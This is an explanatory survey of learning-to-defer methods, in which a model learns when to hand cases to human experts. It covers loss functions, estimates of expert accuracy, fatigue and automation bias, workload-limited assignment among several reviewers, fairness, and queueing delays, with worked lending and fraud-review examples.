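This loss can have local minima where training might get stuck, although it reached zero training error in the researchers' tests on linear problems. They could not establish whether it is also consistent in the ordinary sense, and they left open whether any loss could have both properties. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) proved in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* that such a loss exists.

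Mozannar and colleagues also showed how to minimise the number of errors directly on small problems. They gave each training case two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the classifier is wrong and one for whether the rejector defers, and wrote the problem as a *mixed-integer linear program*. Commercial software can solve such programs exactly, and the user can add conditions, such as a cap on the share of cases deferred or equal error rates for different groups. On simulated data where the lowest achievable error was 7.5%, this method reached 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the new loss and 21.4% for the best earlier method. The method is too slow for large datasets, and it fits the training cases so closely that it needs careful tuning to avoid learning chance patterns in them.

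Even for an unrestricted model, consistency does not show how much training data a method needs. The confidence method and Mozannar and Sontag's softmax loss are both consistent, but when Mozannar and Sontag trained on only 2,000 photographs, the confidence method reached 62.33% accuracy and the softmax loss reached 70.12%. They attribute part of the difference to the confidence method having to train two networks instead of one.

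Coming close to the minimum may not be enough either. Charusaie and colleagues proved a bound for the softmax loss. With two labels and no fee, it guarantees that the team's error is within 5 percentage points of the best only when the surrogate is within about 0.00008 of its minimum. This is a worst-case figure, and real training usually does much better.

All these losses also measure average error, which can hide differences between groups. Mozannar and Sontag tested systems that flag offensive tweets and compared how often they wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English with how often they wrongly flagged other tweets. The difference between the two rates was 0.226 for the classifier alone and 0.03 for a simulated expert with equal accuracy on both groups. When the confidence method combined the classifier with the expert, the difference rose to 0.449.

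### Adding a rejector to a finished model

A lender that buys its model, or builds on a large pretrained one, may be unable to retrain it. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* cites the expense of retraining such models as the main reason to study *two-stage training*, which keeps the model fixed and trains only the deferral rule.

*Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) shows that with one expert and no review cost, training the rejector becomes an ordinary classification problem. Suppose that on 1,000 past applications the model and the officer were both right 870 times and both wrong 20 times. The choice between them made no difference on those 890, so the rejector only has to learn from the other 110 which of the two was right.

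To include a fee, the lender can train the rejector to predict a difference that is +1 if only the officer was right, −1 if only the model was, and 0 otherwise, and defer whenever the prediction exceeds R/E. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) describes this target for systems in which one model passes cases to another. It notes that when the second model's performance is hard to predict, the learned rule may reduce to a threshold on the first model's confidence. The same would apply to an officer whose mistakes follow no visible pattern.

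Two-stage training cannot change what the model knows. If the lender's model has already learned shops, no rejector will get the team above 80%.

### What the benchmarks showed up to 2023

Mozannar and colleagues compared the main methods on the same tasks. The table gives the percentage of test cases that the whole team got right. "Model's confidence only" is a rejector that ignores the expert's abilities, and "mixture loss" is the approach of Madras and colleagues.

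| Task | Realizable loss | Softmax | One-vs-all | Confidence method | Model's confidence only | Mixture loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated data, error-free pair exists | 97.9 | 89.1 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 88.2 | 99.2 |
| Photographs, simulated expert | 79.5 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 62.1 | 74.7 | 55.0 |
| Photographs, human answers | 96.9 | 96.0 | 96.3 | 96.8 | 96.6 | 95.3 |
| Very noisy photographs, human answers | 75.5 | 70.7 | 73.2 | 74.3 | 75.6 | 60.4 |
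| Hate speech, human answers | 92.4 | 91.3 | 91.9 | 92.1 | 92.6 | 90.7 |
| Collapsed lung on X-rays, human answers | 97.6 | 96.3 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.2 | 97.8 |

The mixture loss is realizable-consistent but not consistent. It performed best on the simulated data and worst on the photographs with a simulated expert. In Mozannar and Sontag's earlier tests on photographs, the model trained with it learned never to defer, because the classifier's loss on the training data fell towards zero while the expert's stayed the same.

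Joint training helped most when researchers designed the task so that the expert was much better at some cases than others. For example, the simulated expert for the photographs was perfect on five classes and guessed on the other five. When the answers came from people, most methods scored within a percentage point or two of each other, except on the noisiest photographs. On four of the nine tasks with human answers, the rejector that ignored the expert's abilities scored highest. One possible reason is that people and models often find the same cases hard, which leaves less for a specialised model to gain.

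Mozannar and colleagues recommend trying the confidence method first because it is simple and often does well. They recommend their own loss function most strongly when the model is small, and the exact method when data are limited and a linear model is suitable.

### The case against the extra class

By 2026, researchers were questioning whether to treat deferral as one more class, mainly because this works poorly with several experts. The softmax loss then has a "defer" output for each expert. Suppose the lender hires two more officers who are also right about 95% of the self-employed applicants. The weights now add up to 3.85, and the ideal share of "repay" falls from 36% to 18%, although nothing about the applicants has changed. The differences between labels shrink with every new expert, and the classifier underfits even without a fee.

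Liu and colleagues measured the damage on ImageNet, a large standard collection of photographs, using simulated experts who each specialised in five breeds of dog. When the number of experts rose from 4 to 20, the team's error rose from 42.7% to 48.0% with the softmax loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% with one-vs-all, even though adding experts should never make the best possible team worse. For each training case, their remedy counts only the correct expert whom the model currently scores highest. With 20 experts, it reduced the error to 41.3% with softmax and 42.3% with one-vs-all.

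Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*, object to this design because its loss makes labels and experts compete for the same total, which distorts the estimates for both. An applicant either repays or defaults, so the chances of the two labels must add up to 1. But an officer can be right in either case, and several officers can be right at once.

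Montreuil and colleagues also criticise Liu and colleagues' remedy. When two experts are both right, training raises the score of the one already ahead and lowers the other's as if that expert had been wrong, so a small early lead can become permanent. In a simulation with a rare specialist, the remedy never selected the specialist on cases that other experts also got right, while Montreuil and colleagues' own loss selected the specialist on those cases with a probability of 0.994.

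Their *decoupled* loss applies softmax to the labels alone and gives each expert a separate yes-or-no output. Any fee enters only the experts' part and the final comparison, so it no longer blurs the labels. On photographs with 32 simulated experts whose abilities largely overlapped, the team trained with this loss was right 91.9% of the time, compared with 90.8% for the classifier alone. Teams trained with the older losses did worse than the classifier alone, scoring 88.0% with one-vs-all and 71.2% with the original softmax loss.

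The differences were much smaller with real people's answers. When the system could choose among 20 human answers per photograph, accuracy was 96.2% with the decoupled loss, 96.0% with one-vs-all and 95.6% with softmax. These accuracy tests all used at least five experts. With a single officer, the softmax loss divides the label probabilities by at most 2, so the critique is weaker for a lender like the one in the example.

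The decoupled loss also gives up part of the original reason for joint training. Its label term counts every case in full, whether or not an expert could handle it, so the small model would learn shops again and the team would score 80%. In a test on pictures of clothing, the researchers used separate networks for labels and experts. Training them together rather than one after the other changed average accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Letting the two parts share their lower layers raised average accuracy from about 95.5% to 95.9%. In this design, joint training improves the features that both parts use, but it doesn't steer the classifier towards the cases that the expert gets wrong, so a lender whose model is too small to learn everything still needs a loss that steers it towards those cases.

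## Estimating how often the human is wrong

Every method so far needs an estimate of h, the expert's chance of being right on the case at hand. The expert's average accuracy is a poor substitute.

Suppose a loan officer is right on 90% of applications. She is right on 98% of those from salaried applicants, who submit three quarters of the total, and on 66% of those from the self-employed, who submit the rest. A review costs 5% as much as an error.

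| Applicants | Model right | Officer right | Threshold from her average | Threshold from her record on this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 90% | 98% | 85%, so keep | 93%, so defer |
| Self-employed | 80% | 66% | 85%, so defer | 61%, so keep |

A rejector that uses the reviewer's average error rate makes the wrong deferral decision for both groups. Per 100 applications, its errors and review fees are together equivalent to 17.25 errors, compared with 12.5 for never deferring and 10.25 for the correct rule.

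### Learning from recorded answers

The confidence method and the joint losses both estimate h from past applications, by learning to predict from the file whether the officer's answer was correct.

Estimating how often the human is wrong takes a lot of data. If the officer was right on 34 of 40 applications of one kind, the estimated accuracy is 85%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 74% to 96%. Narrowing it to five points either way, which is the size of the review fee in this example, would take about 200 applications of that kind.

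Few datasets contain that many answers from one person, so researchers often simulate the expert. In one test, Liu and colleagues used photographs in 100 classes. Each simulated expert was right 94% of the time on two classes of living things and 75% on the other living things, and guessed on everything else.

Experts whose mistakes depend only on the class of the photograph make deferral look easier than it is. The classifier is already learning to recognise the class, so the rejector can easily learn when these experts are likely to be wrong. People also make mistakes on blurred or unusual photographs of any class.

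Researchers also choose how good the simulated expert is. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) used experts who were always right on eight of ten classes and always wrong on the other two. It paired them with a deliberately small classifier, because a better one would have left little reason to defer. Deferring to these experts outperformed the classifier alone by 12.7 percentage points. When the experts knew only two classes, the same method did 3.6 points worse than the classifier alone.

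Even when a test uses human answers, each "expert" in it may not be a single person. CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 photographs, has about 51 answers per image, collected from 2,571 workers in total. Montreuil and colleagues, who used it in a test, note that each of their "experts" is an annotation slot, which different workers may fill for different images. A rejector trained on such data can learn which photographs people find hard, but not one person's strengths.

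### Missing answers, new people and changing skill

A working system records the expert's answers only on the cases it defers. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of fraud analysts who review perhaps 5% of purchases, chosen because the model is unsure about them. Predicting how the analysts would have answered the other 95% is unreliable, because those purchases are of a different kind from the ones they reviewed. In a team, the records for each member are even sparser. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) points out that real data usually have answers from only one or a few experts per case, while the consistent multi-expert methods then available needed an answer from every expert on every case.

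Ramgolam and colleagues tried to fill in missing expert answers with a model that uses a small set of one expert's past answers, along with the correct ones, to predict whether that expert would be right on a new image. When the model is at least 95% confident in a prediction, it treats that prediction as a real answer and learns to make the same one for a distorted copy of the image. It then fills in the missing answers, and a deferral system trains on the completed data. With 100 real answers per expert, the classifier and experts together were right on 88.8% of the CIFAR-10 photographs, compared with 76.3% for the classifier alone and 82% for the experts alone.

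The method works only if the expert's mistakes are consistent, and a few random mistakes among the 100 initial answers can do disproportionate damage. Those answers were also spread evenly over the classes, whereas a lender that already defers would mostly have answers on difficult cases.

A rejector may also have to handle experts who join after it is trained. Tailor, Patra and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Defer to a Population*, simulated three experts who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time. On one group of cases, the classifier could only guess. A rejector trained on the average expert applied the same rule to all three, so it sent too many cases to the worst expert and too few to the best.

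Their alternative gives the rejector a sample of the current expert's past answers. One version gives more weight to answers on cases similar to the new one. In the simulation, the rejector sent the whole difficult group to the best expert and nothing to the worst. The researchers also tested the method on photographs, traffic signs and skin lesions, with samples of 50 to 140 answers from simulated experts. The method's advantage was largest when the experts had different specialities and shrank as they became more alike.

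Tailor and colleagues suggest that a new radiologist could diagnose some old cases before starting a shift. This takes expert time, and the method assumes that the newcomer resembles the people in the training data. In one test without a sample of past answers, the system decided nearly 99% of cases itself.

A familiar expert can also get better or worse over time. Mou and colleagues designed a rejector that tracks whether the expert was right on recently deferred cases. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with simulated experts whose accuracy rose and fell like that of three real CIFAR-10H workers. The rejector raised the team's accuracy by 3.3, 2.2 and 0.9 percentage points over a standard rejector that ignores time. With the workers' real answers, the gains were 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the last was too small to distinguish from chance.

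Most of the improvement came from learning in advance when each expert tended to tire. Withholding all feedback on the expert's recent answers lowered performance by at most 0.36 points. Feedback became more useful when the expert departed from the usual pattern, but the system gets none while it isn't deferring, so it may not detect that a tired expert has recovered.

How often drift matters in practice is less clear. Only 18 of the 2,571 workers lost more than 10 points of accuracy between the first and second halves of their session, and the three whom Mou and colleagues chose had unusually clear swings. Drift changes a decision only if the expert's accuracy crosses the model's. For chest X-rays, the researchers based their simulated expert on a study of how radiology residents tire over a working week. Realistic drift was too small to change the deferral decisions, so the gains they report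 on X-rays come from a stress test in which they exaggerated it.

The cases can also change. Leitão and colleagues point out that fraudsters adapt to detection, and a new kind of fraud may be unlike anything in the model's or the analysts' records. The rejector then has to extrapolate both probabilities. In *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026) estimate how much of the system's uncertainty comes from a lack of relevant training data, and use that estimate to choose between deferral policies. In fraud detection tests, both versions of their approach outperformed the leading existing methods and were better calibrated.

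### How deferral changes the person

Most of these methods assume that the rejector doesn't affect the expert's accuracy. Mozannar and colleagues, for example, model the expert as a "fixed predictor". But the rejector determines how many cases the expert sees, which ones, and what the expert knows about the machine's prediction, all of which can affect accuracy.

Fatigue depends on the number of cases. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, cite a study of mammogram reading in which radiologists' recall, the share of abnormal cases they caught, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive readings. In their simulation, accuracy rises briefly as the expert warms up and then falls along an S-shaped curve. After n deferred cases, it is

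floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + exp(k × (n − midpoint)))

where k sets how steep the decline is. With a peak of 95%, a floor of 65%, a midpoint of 40 cases and a k of 0.1, the expert is right about 91% of the time after 20 cases, 80% after 40 and 69% after 60. If reviews are free, a model that is right 75% of the time should stop deferring after about 47 cases.

When an expert tires, each deferral makes them slightly worse at later ones, so the rejector can't treat cases separately. It should save the expert's fresh hours for the cases where they help most. Zhang and colleagues trained a rejector to do this by trial and error, giving it a running count of deferred cases and a limit on how many it could defer.

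They averaged accuracy over every possible share of deferred cases. On photographs in 100 classes, their method scored 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best method that ignored fatigue. On three other datasets, the gain was 0.9 to 1.5 points. The experts were simulated and followed the kind of fatigue curve that the method had trained on, so these results are better evidence that knowing the curve helps than that the curve fits real people.

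The mix of cases matters as well as the number. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested three deferral methods on chest X-rays, about 3% of which showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all the images, they deferred 38% to 48% of those with a collapsed lung. In a batch of 1,000 images, the 100 deferred would include 12 to 15 collapsed lungs, compared with about 3 in a random 100.

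They then asked 226 people to sort 150 photographs of galaxies into smooth and non-smooth. One group saw equal numbers of each, one saw 90% smooth galaxies, and one saw 90% non-smooth. People were right about smooth galaxies 72% of the time in the balanced group, but 62% when most of the galaxies were smooth. They were also less accurate on non-smooth galaxies when that type was common.

The opposite happens in airport screening, where people tend to miss rare items. Pesenti and colleagues suspect that participants expected an even mix and began to doubt themselves after a long run of identical answers. When people in the unbalanced groups switched to the other answer, they were wrong more often after a longer run. The participants were not specialists, and nobody told them whether they were right or what mix to expect. The researchers suggest warning people about the mix, which might help.

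In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025), 259 clinicians decided whether to treat hospital patients for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They assessed three patients unaided and then six with an AI model's predictions. For a random half of the clinicians, the system hid all of the model's wrong predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed the message "the model defers to you".

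The table covers only the predictions that the system hid or would have hidden.

| Clinicians' situation | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI's predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI defers | 55% | 42% | 41% |

The drop from 62% to 50% is evidence of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely on a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. Deferring removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The overall drop from 62% to 55% could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

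The clinicians may have taken the absence of a prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it, even though they had to confirm beforehand that it wasn't one. Or the predictions still shown for other conditions may have drawn their attention. Missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool in practice and by 2 points among those who had, though the study was too small to compare these groups formally. The study was also an online survey, and the cases without AI always came first, so the order may have contributed to the increase.

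A rejector trained on the clinicians' earlier answers would estimate their accuracy at 62%, when their true accuracy might be 55%. With a review fee of 5%, the rejector would defer whenever the model's chance of being right was below 57%, but the correct threshold at 55% accuracy would be 50%. Average accuracy also doesn't show the change in the type of error. Jabbour and colleagues note that undertreatment may be more harmful than overtreatment for these patients.

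Deferral can also improve people's answers. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) reports that, in an experiment with conservation data, people were significantly more accurate when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its prediction. That system either showed or hid its whole answer, whereas the clinicians saw part of it. Ideally, a lender would therefore record its officers' answers with the same screen and message they will see once deferral begins.

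There is less evidence on how receiving only hard cases affects people. Pesenti and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which people felt more capable and more satisfied when working on cases an AI had deferred than on randomly chosen ones. The clinicians, however, rated cases as slightly harder when the AI deferred (1.27 on a four-point scale) than before it was introduced (1.17).

None of these experiments could detect whether people get worse at decisions they stop practicing. The clinicians' survey took about 20 minutes, while an officer who no longer sees routine applications might lose her skill at judging them over months. If so, her old record on routine applications would overstate how well she could handle them when the model failed.

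### When the correct answer is someone's opinion

In all these estimates, the expert's answer counts as right when it matches the recorded label, but that label is often a human judgment too. In a widely used hate-speech dataset, the label is the majority vote of three people. Zhang and colleagues likewise treated the majority vote of three pathologists as the correct label for images of colon tissue.

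If the expert is one of the three voters, their own vote helps decide whether they are counted as right. Suppose three people answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each is right 80% of the time. Each matches the majority 84% of the time. If one of them guesses at random instead, that person still matches the majority 66% of the time, because the guess decides the outcome whenever the other two disagree.

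Selecting cases by agreement distorts the figures further. The original test set of colon images included only those on which all three pathologists agreed, so each pathologist would score 100% on it.

Shared mistakes are harder to correct for. If three loan officers have all learned to distrust seasonal income, they will all refuse a seasonal worker who would have repaid. That refusal will be labeled correct, and a model that approves the loan will be marked wrong. A rejector trained on these labels will learn to send such applicants to the officers, who are wrong about them. Adding a fourth officer with the same training wouldn't reveal the problem.

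Leitão and colleagues therefore include labels independent of the human decision-makers in their list of requirements that learning to defer often can't meet. One partial solution is to test people on a small set of cases with reliable answers. In *L2CU*, Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen (2026) train their system on consensus labels when nothing better exists, but have each new user label a short set with known correct answers before the system starts working with that user. A lender could build such a set from loans whose outcomes it knows, but the set would not include applicants it had refused.

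## Dividing cases among several experts with limited time

Most lenders employ several officers, who differ in knowledge, pay and the number of files they can read in a day. The rejector therefore has to determine both whether to defer a case and which officer should receive it.

### One model, several experts

The deferral rule extends to several experts. The rejector computes the cost of deferring to each expert j from that expert's accuracy and fee, (1 − hⱼ) × E + Rⱼ, and picks the cheapest option, which may be the model. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (Verma, Barrejón and Nalisnick, 2023) derives this rule for experts without fees, where the case goes to the model or expert most likely to be right.

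Suppose an error costs $1,000 and the model has an 85% chance of being right about a file. A senior officer would be right 97% of the time and costs $80. A junior officer would be right 92% of the time and costs $20. The expected cost is $150 for the model, $110 for the senior officer and $100 for the junior officer, so the junior officer gets the file.

The rule needs a good estimate of every expert's accuracy. Verma and colleagues showed that with the softmax loss, each expert's estimated accuracy depends on the outputs for all the others, so one bad estimate can distort the rest. When extra opinions cost almost nothing, they suggest asking a small group of experts, whose size varies from case to case.

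### When another case needs the best expert

This rule considers each case on its own. If one officer is the best at everything, it sends her every file, as Alves and colleagues point out in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*. With daily limits, the lender has to plan a whole batch together. It looks for the assignment with the lowest total expected cost that meets two conditions:

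- every case goes to exactly one decision-maker
- no expert receives more cases than their limit for the day

Suppose two officers, Rosa and Tom, each have time to review one more application today, and three are waiting. Both are on salary, so another review costs nothing extra.

| Application | Model right | Rosa right | Tom right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakery | 80% | 98% | 95% |
| Farm | 70% | 96% | 72% |
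| Taxi firm | 85% | 90% | 88% |

If the lender takes the files in order, the bakery goes to Rosa. The farm then goes to Tom, who is barely better at it than the model, and the model decides the taxi firm. The expected number of errors is 0.02 + 0.28 + 0.15 = 0.45.

The lender can do better by comparing how much each officer adds to the model's chance of being right. Rosa adds 18 points on the bakery, 26 on the farm and 5 on the taxi firm, while Tom adds 15, 2 and 3. Of the six ways to give them one file each, the best is to give Rosa the farm and Tom the bakery, which adds 41 points and lowers the expected errors to 0.24. Rosa would add more than Tom on the bakery, but Tom would add only 2 points on the farm.

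Checking every way to assign cases to experts soon becomes impossible as the batch grows, but fast exact methods exist when each case takes up one slot. Alves and colleagues used a general-purpose solver and found no significant improvement from running it for more than 60 seconds.

### Fraud review with unequal costs

Alves and colleagues designed their system for teams of fraud analysts. A classifier estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent. A separate model uses the application and an analyst's identity to estimate the chance that the analyst would judge it correctly. The solver then divides the batch. Because one model covers the whole team, it can learn habits that the analysts share and still give a separate estimate for each analyst. The model also needs only one analyst's answer per past case.

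In the main setting, missing a fraud was treated as about 17.5 times as bad as a false alarm, so in training each legitimate application had 5.7% of the weight of a fraudulent one. These weights lead to the right choice for a single case, but they distort how the experts' limited time is divided between cases. An application with a 50% chance of fraud has about eight times as much at stake as one with a 1% chance, but the solver adds up the weighted chances of being right as if the two mattered equally.

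The researchers tested the system on a public dataset of one million artificial bank-account applications, modelled on real ones, of which 1.1% were fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, and the system divided these among the classifier and nine simulated analysts, with about a tenth going to each. A program generated the analysts' answers by flipping the correct label with a probability that depended on the application's details and its alert score.

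The table gives the cost of errors per 100 flagged applications in the main setting, counting a missed fraud as 1. The columns differ in the share of legitimate applications that the alert model wrongly flagged.

| Policy for flagged applications | 5% wrongly flagged | 15% wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Reject them all | 4.79 | 5.27 |
| Classifier decides them all | 4.58 | 4.01 |
| Random split | 4.0 | 3.5 |
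| One-vs-all, next-best analyst when the best is full | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| Alves and colleagues' method | 3.40 | 3.19 |

Across six settings with different alert levels and cost ratios, the reported reduction in the cost of errors averaged 8.4%. The method did significantly better than one-vs-all in five of the six. In the remaining setting, where there were few alerts and false alarms had a very low cost, it did no better than a random split. The one-vs-all baseline estimates accuracy differently and assigns cases one at a time, so these tests don't show how much of the gain came from better estimates and how much from planning the whole batch.

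### How a budget becomes a price

Suppose that at a review cost of 50 dollars, the deferral rule would send 70 files a day to officers who have time for 40. The lender can rank the 70 by how much a review lowers the expected cost of errors. If reviewing the 40th file saves 120 dollars and reviewing the 41st saves 118, the lender can raise the review cost in the rule to 119 dollars, and the rule will select the top 40.

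The extra 69 dollars is the *shadow price* of the officers' time. Nobody pays it, but it makes each file compete with the other files that need the same slot. The deferral rule becomes

m < h − (R + shadow price) / E

The lender can also use the ranking to work out what more staff time is worth. One more slot would save 118 dollars in errors for a 50-dollar fee. If the officers had time for all 70 files, the shadow price, or the value of one more slot, would be zero.

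When there are several experts, each has their own penalty, which is subtracted from their chance of being right. In the example with three applications, suppose the penalty is 10 points for Rosa and 5 for Tom. The scores for the model, Rosa and Tom are then 80, 88 and 90 on the bakery, 70, 86 and 67 on the farm, and 85, 80 and 83 on the taxi firm. Picking the highest score for each application gives the best assignment, without comparing applications with each other. In *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026) proved that when each decision-maker must handle a fixed share of the work, the best policy always has this form.

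Limited review time can be harder to allocate when many cases are identical. Suppose there is room for 40 reviews, 30 identical files would each gain 100 dollars from a review, and a second group of 20 identical files would each gain 90. A rule that must treat identical files alike can defer only one of the two groups. Charusaie and Samadi (2024) proved in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* that finding the best rule of this kind is NP-hard, because it includes the knapsack problem of packing items of different sizes and values into a limited space. A rule that can choose at random could defer all 30 files in the first group and a random half of the second, but two identical applicants may then receive different treatment.

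A penalty for deferring that was learned in training can also be wrong when the system is used, for example when three of nine analysts are on holiday. Alves and colleagues therefore supply the limits only when the system assigns a batch of cases. Zhang and colleagues, whose rejector tracks fatigue, instead build the limits into training. When the system defers too much, the penalty for deferring rises, and when it defers too little, a separate penalty pushes it to defer more. To have it defer about 60% of cases, they set the limits at 55% and 65%.

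Wu and colleagues adjust each decision-maker's penalty while the system works, using a running tally that rises when that person or program gets a case and falls when someone else does. The system subtracts a multiple of the tally from the decision-maker's estimated accuracy. For an expert who should receive 20% of cases, the standard setting adds a 40-point penalty after each assignment and removes 10 points for each case that goes elsewhere. An expert who has just received a case will therefore get the next one only if they are much better at it than anyone else.

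The system learns each decision-maker's strengths while assigning cases, using the results of earlier ones. In one test, the decision-makers were two image classifiers, trained on tissue samples from different hospitals and tested on 2,000 images from another hospital. With the work split evenly, the error rate was about 23%, compared with 16% for an optimistic benchmark that had no workload limits and had learned from all the test data in advance. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to the system having to learn while it assigned cases.

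Their method beat random assignment at every split they tried, including in a test that paired a human annotator with an image classifier. In that test, the team did not always beat its better member. Assigning cases in batches of 100 lowered errors slightly, but much larger batches did worse because the system learned from its results too late. In all these tests, the correct answer was available right after each decision, whereas a lender may wait years to learn whether a loan was good.

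### Paying for answers during training

Experts' time also limits training. The standard methods need every expert's answer to every training case, so a lender with 10 officers and 5,000 past files would need 50,000 reviews before the system deferred any cases.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of expert answers collected in training to at most one per case. Its algorithm keeps a set of candidate deferral rules. For each training case, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to query them if the remaining rules disagree more about that expert on that case. As answers come in, the algorithm discards rules that are clearly worse than the best one, so the remaining rules disagree less and it queries experts less often.

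Asking selectively would bias the training data, so the algorithm weights each answer by 1 divided by the chance of obtaining it. If it picks an expert with probability one third and then asks them with probability one half, their answer counts six times.

On ten datasets, this method was about as accurate as training on every expert's answers. It used 35% to 40% as many answers on most of the two-class datasets and under 30% on those with more classes. Much of the saving comes from allowing only one answer per case, which alone halves the number of answers with two experts and removes over 96% of them with 26. The experts were also simulated, and each was always right about one class and guessed on the rest. Real officers' strengths are probably less distinct, so the algorithm may need more answers to learn them.

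### Who bears the cost

All these methods minimise the costs the operator enters, so a lender that leaves out the applicant's losses will review too few refusals. When reviews are scarce, they will also go to applications on which the lender has more to lose, instead of to those refusals.

The way cases are divided can also harm reviewers. If the system sends the hardest files to the best analyst, her measured accuracy falls, while colleagues with easy files look better than they are. Alves and colleagues warn that this could make performance reviews unfair. They suggest regularly giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, which would allow a fair comparison and provide new training data. Daily limits also keep the system from overloading the best reviewers. Zhang and colleagues cite a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, more than three times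 the usual number.

For applicants, it matters both who gets a review and how good the reviewer is. Madras and colleagues studied this using health records and data on criminal defendants from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending. The reviewers in the study were neural networks with extra information. On the COMPAS data, they penalised the system in training if its rates of false positives and false negatives differed between Black defendants and others. The penalty applied to the final decisions of the model and reviewer together, so it covered mistakes by either.

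When the simulated reviewer was strongly biased, the system deferred the two groups at different rates to offset the bias, and it balanced accuracy and fairness better than a rejector that ignored the reviewer's behaviour. In another test, the reviewer was unreliable about younger defendants, and the system deferred fewer of their cases. The most accurate systems there also had the highest accuracy for whichever subgroup they served worst. But the fairness method needs each person's group at decision time, as *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out, and a lender may not have that information or be allowed to use it.

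Checking the model and the reviewers separately can miss unfairness in their combined decisions. Suppose the model and the officer are each wrong about 10% of the applicants in each of two towns. In one town they make mistakes about different people, so a good rejector can avoid nearly all the errors. In the other they are wrong about the same people, so the error rate stays at 10%. Charusaie and Samadi note that a fair classifier and a fair expert can form an unfair team for this kind of reason. They treat fairness as a limit on the team's decisions, alongside any limit on reviews, and choose the classifier and rejector together. In tests on COMPAS and US income data, their method kept to the fairness limits better than the comparison methods.

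A simpler check is to compare how often a model defers on cases from each group. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) does this for a model that predicts how pupils will answer maths questions. The model abstained on 19% to 22% of cases in each gender group, but on 15% to 18% for younger pupils and 22% to 29% for older ones. The paper attributes the age difference to harder questions and does not consider it unfair.

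Unequal deferral rates can also come from gaps in the training data. When Pesenti and colleagues made one class of tweets scarce in that data, its share of the deferred tweets rose from about half to about nine tenths. They tested classes of tweets, not groups of people, but a lender's model could make less confident predictions about applicants from a small minority for the same reason.

Equal deferral rates can also hide differences in who is deferred. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* (2018) describes a way to defer the same share of each group while leaving both groups' remaining cases with the same mix of risk scores. Suppose 60% of one group and 40% of another have low-risk scores, and everyone else has high-risk scores. Deferring 20% of each group can leave both evenly split between low and high scores, but only if everyone deferred from the first group has a low-risk score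 and everyone deferred from the second has a high-risk score. If review mainly means delay, the delay in the first group falls entirely on applicants with low-risk scores.

Whether a higher deferral rate harms a group depends on how well the reviewers judge its members. Leitão and colleagues warn that a system designed without regard to fairness may worsen existing biases. The pattern of deferrals can also reveal private information, according to *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. For instance, if a lender's system sent nearly all recent immigrants' files to an officer, anyone who knew that a file had gone to review could guess that the applicant might be a recent immigrant.

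There is little evidence on how daily limits affect fairness. In medical imaging, *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* found no existing benchmark that tests fairness, deferral and workload limits together.

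## Queues, slow answers and absent humans

Two loan officers who can together review 40 files a day can keep up with 40 files that arrive throughout the day. If all 40 arrive at nine in the morning, the last applicant waits until evening. Such a wait matters little for a loan but a great deal for a driverless car stopped in the middle of a junction.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 driverless taxis. Each sends a remote operator one request for help an hour, and each request takes 20 seconds to answer. Ten operators can answer 1,800 requests an hour, well above the usual 1,000. If every taxi starts sending requests ten times as often, 10,000 arrive each hour and the backlog grows by 8,200 an hour. After one hour, a new request would wait more than four and a half hours.

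That calculation assumes that the taxis keep driving and sending requests while they wait. If each taxi instead stops until it gets an answer, it sends no new requests, and the queue levels off when about 820 taxis are stuck. The other 180 then send 1,800 requests an hour, which is all the operators can handle. About three quarters of the fleet would be stuck within 15 minutes. Doubling the staff would still leave 640 taxis stuck, and answering 10,000 requests an hour would take 56 operators. The original ten could keep up if each taxi sent fewer than two requests an hour.

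### The price of a place in the queue

The deferral rule so far has used a fixed review cost, R, which leaves out the delay that deferring one case causes for later ones. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces R with the *marginal cost of deferral*, M, which is the review fee plus the expected increase in future costs from making the queue one case longer.

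Their experts are always right, so Chow's rule applies with M as the penalty. The system should accept the model's answer when its chance of being right, m, is high enough:

m ≥ 1 − M/E

If the experts answer every case before the next one arrives, M is just the fee.

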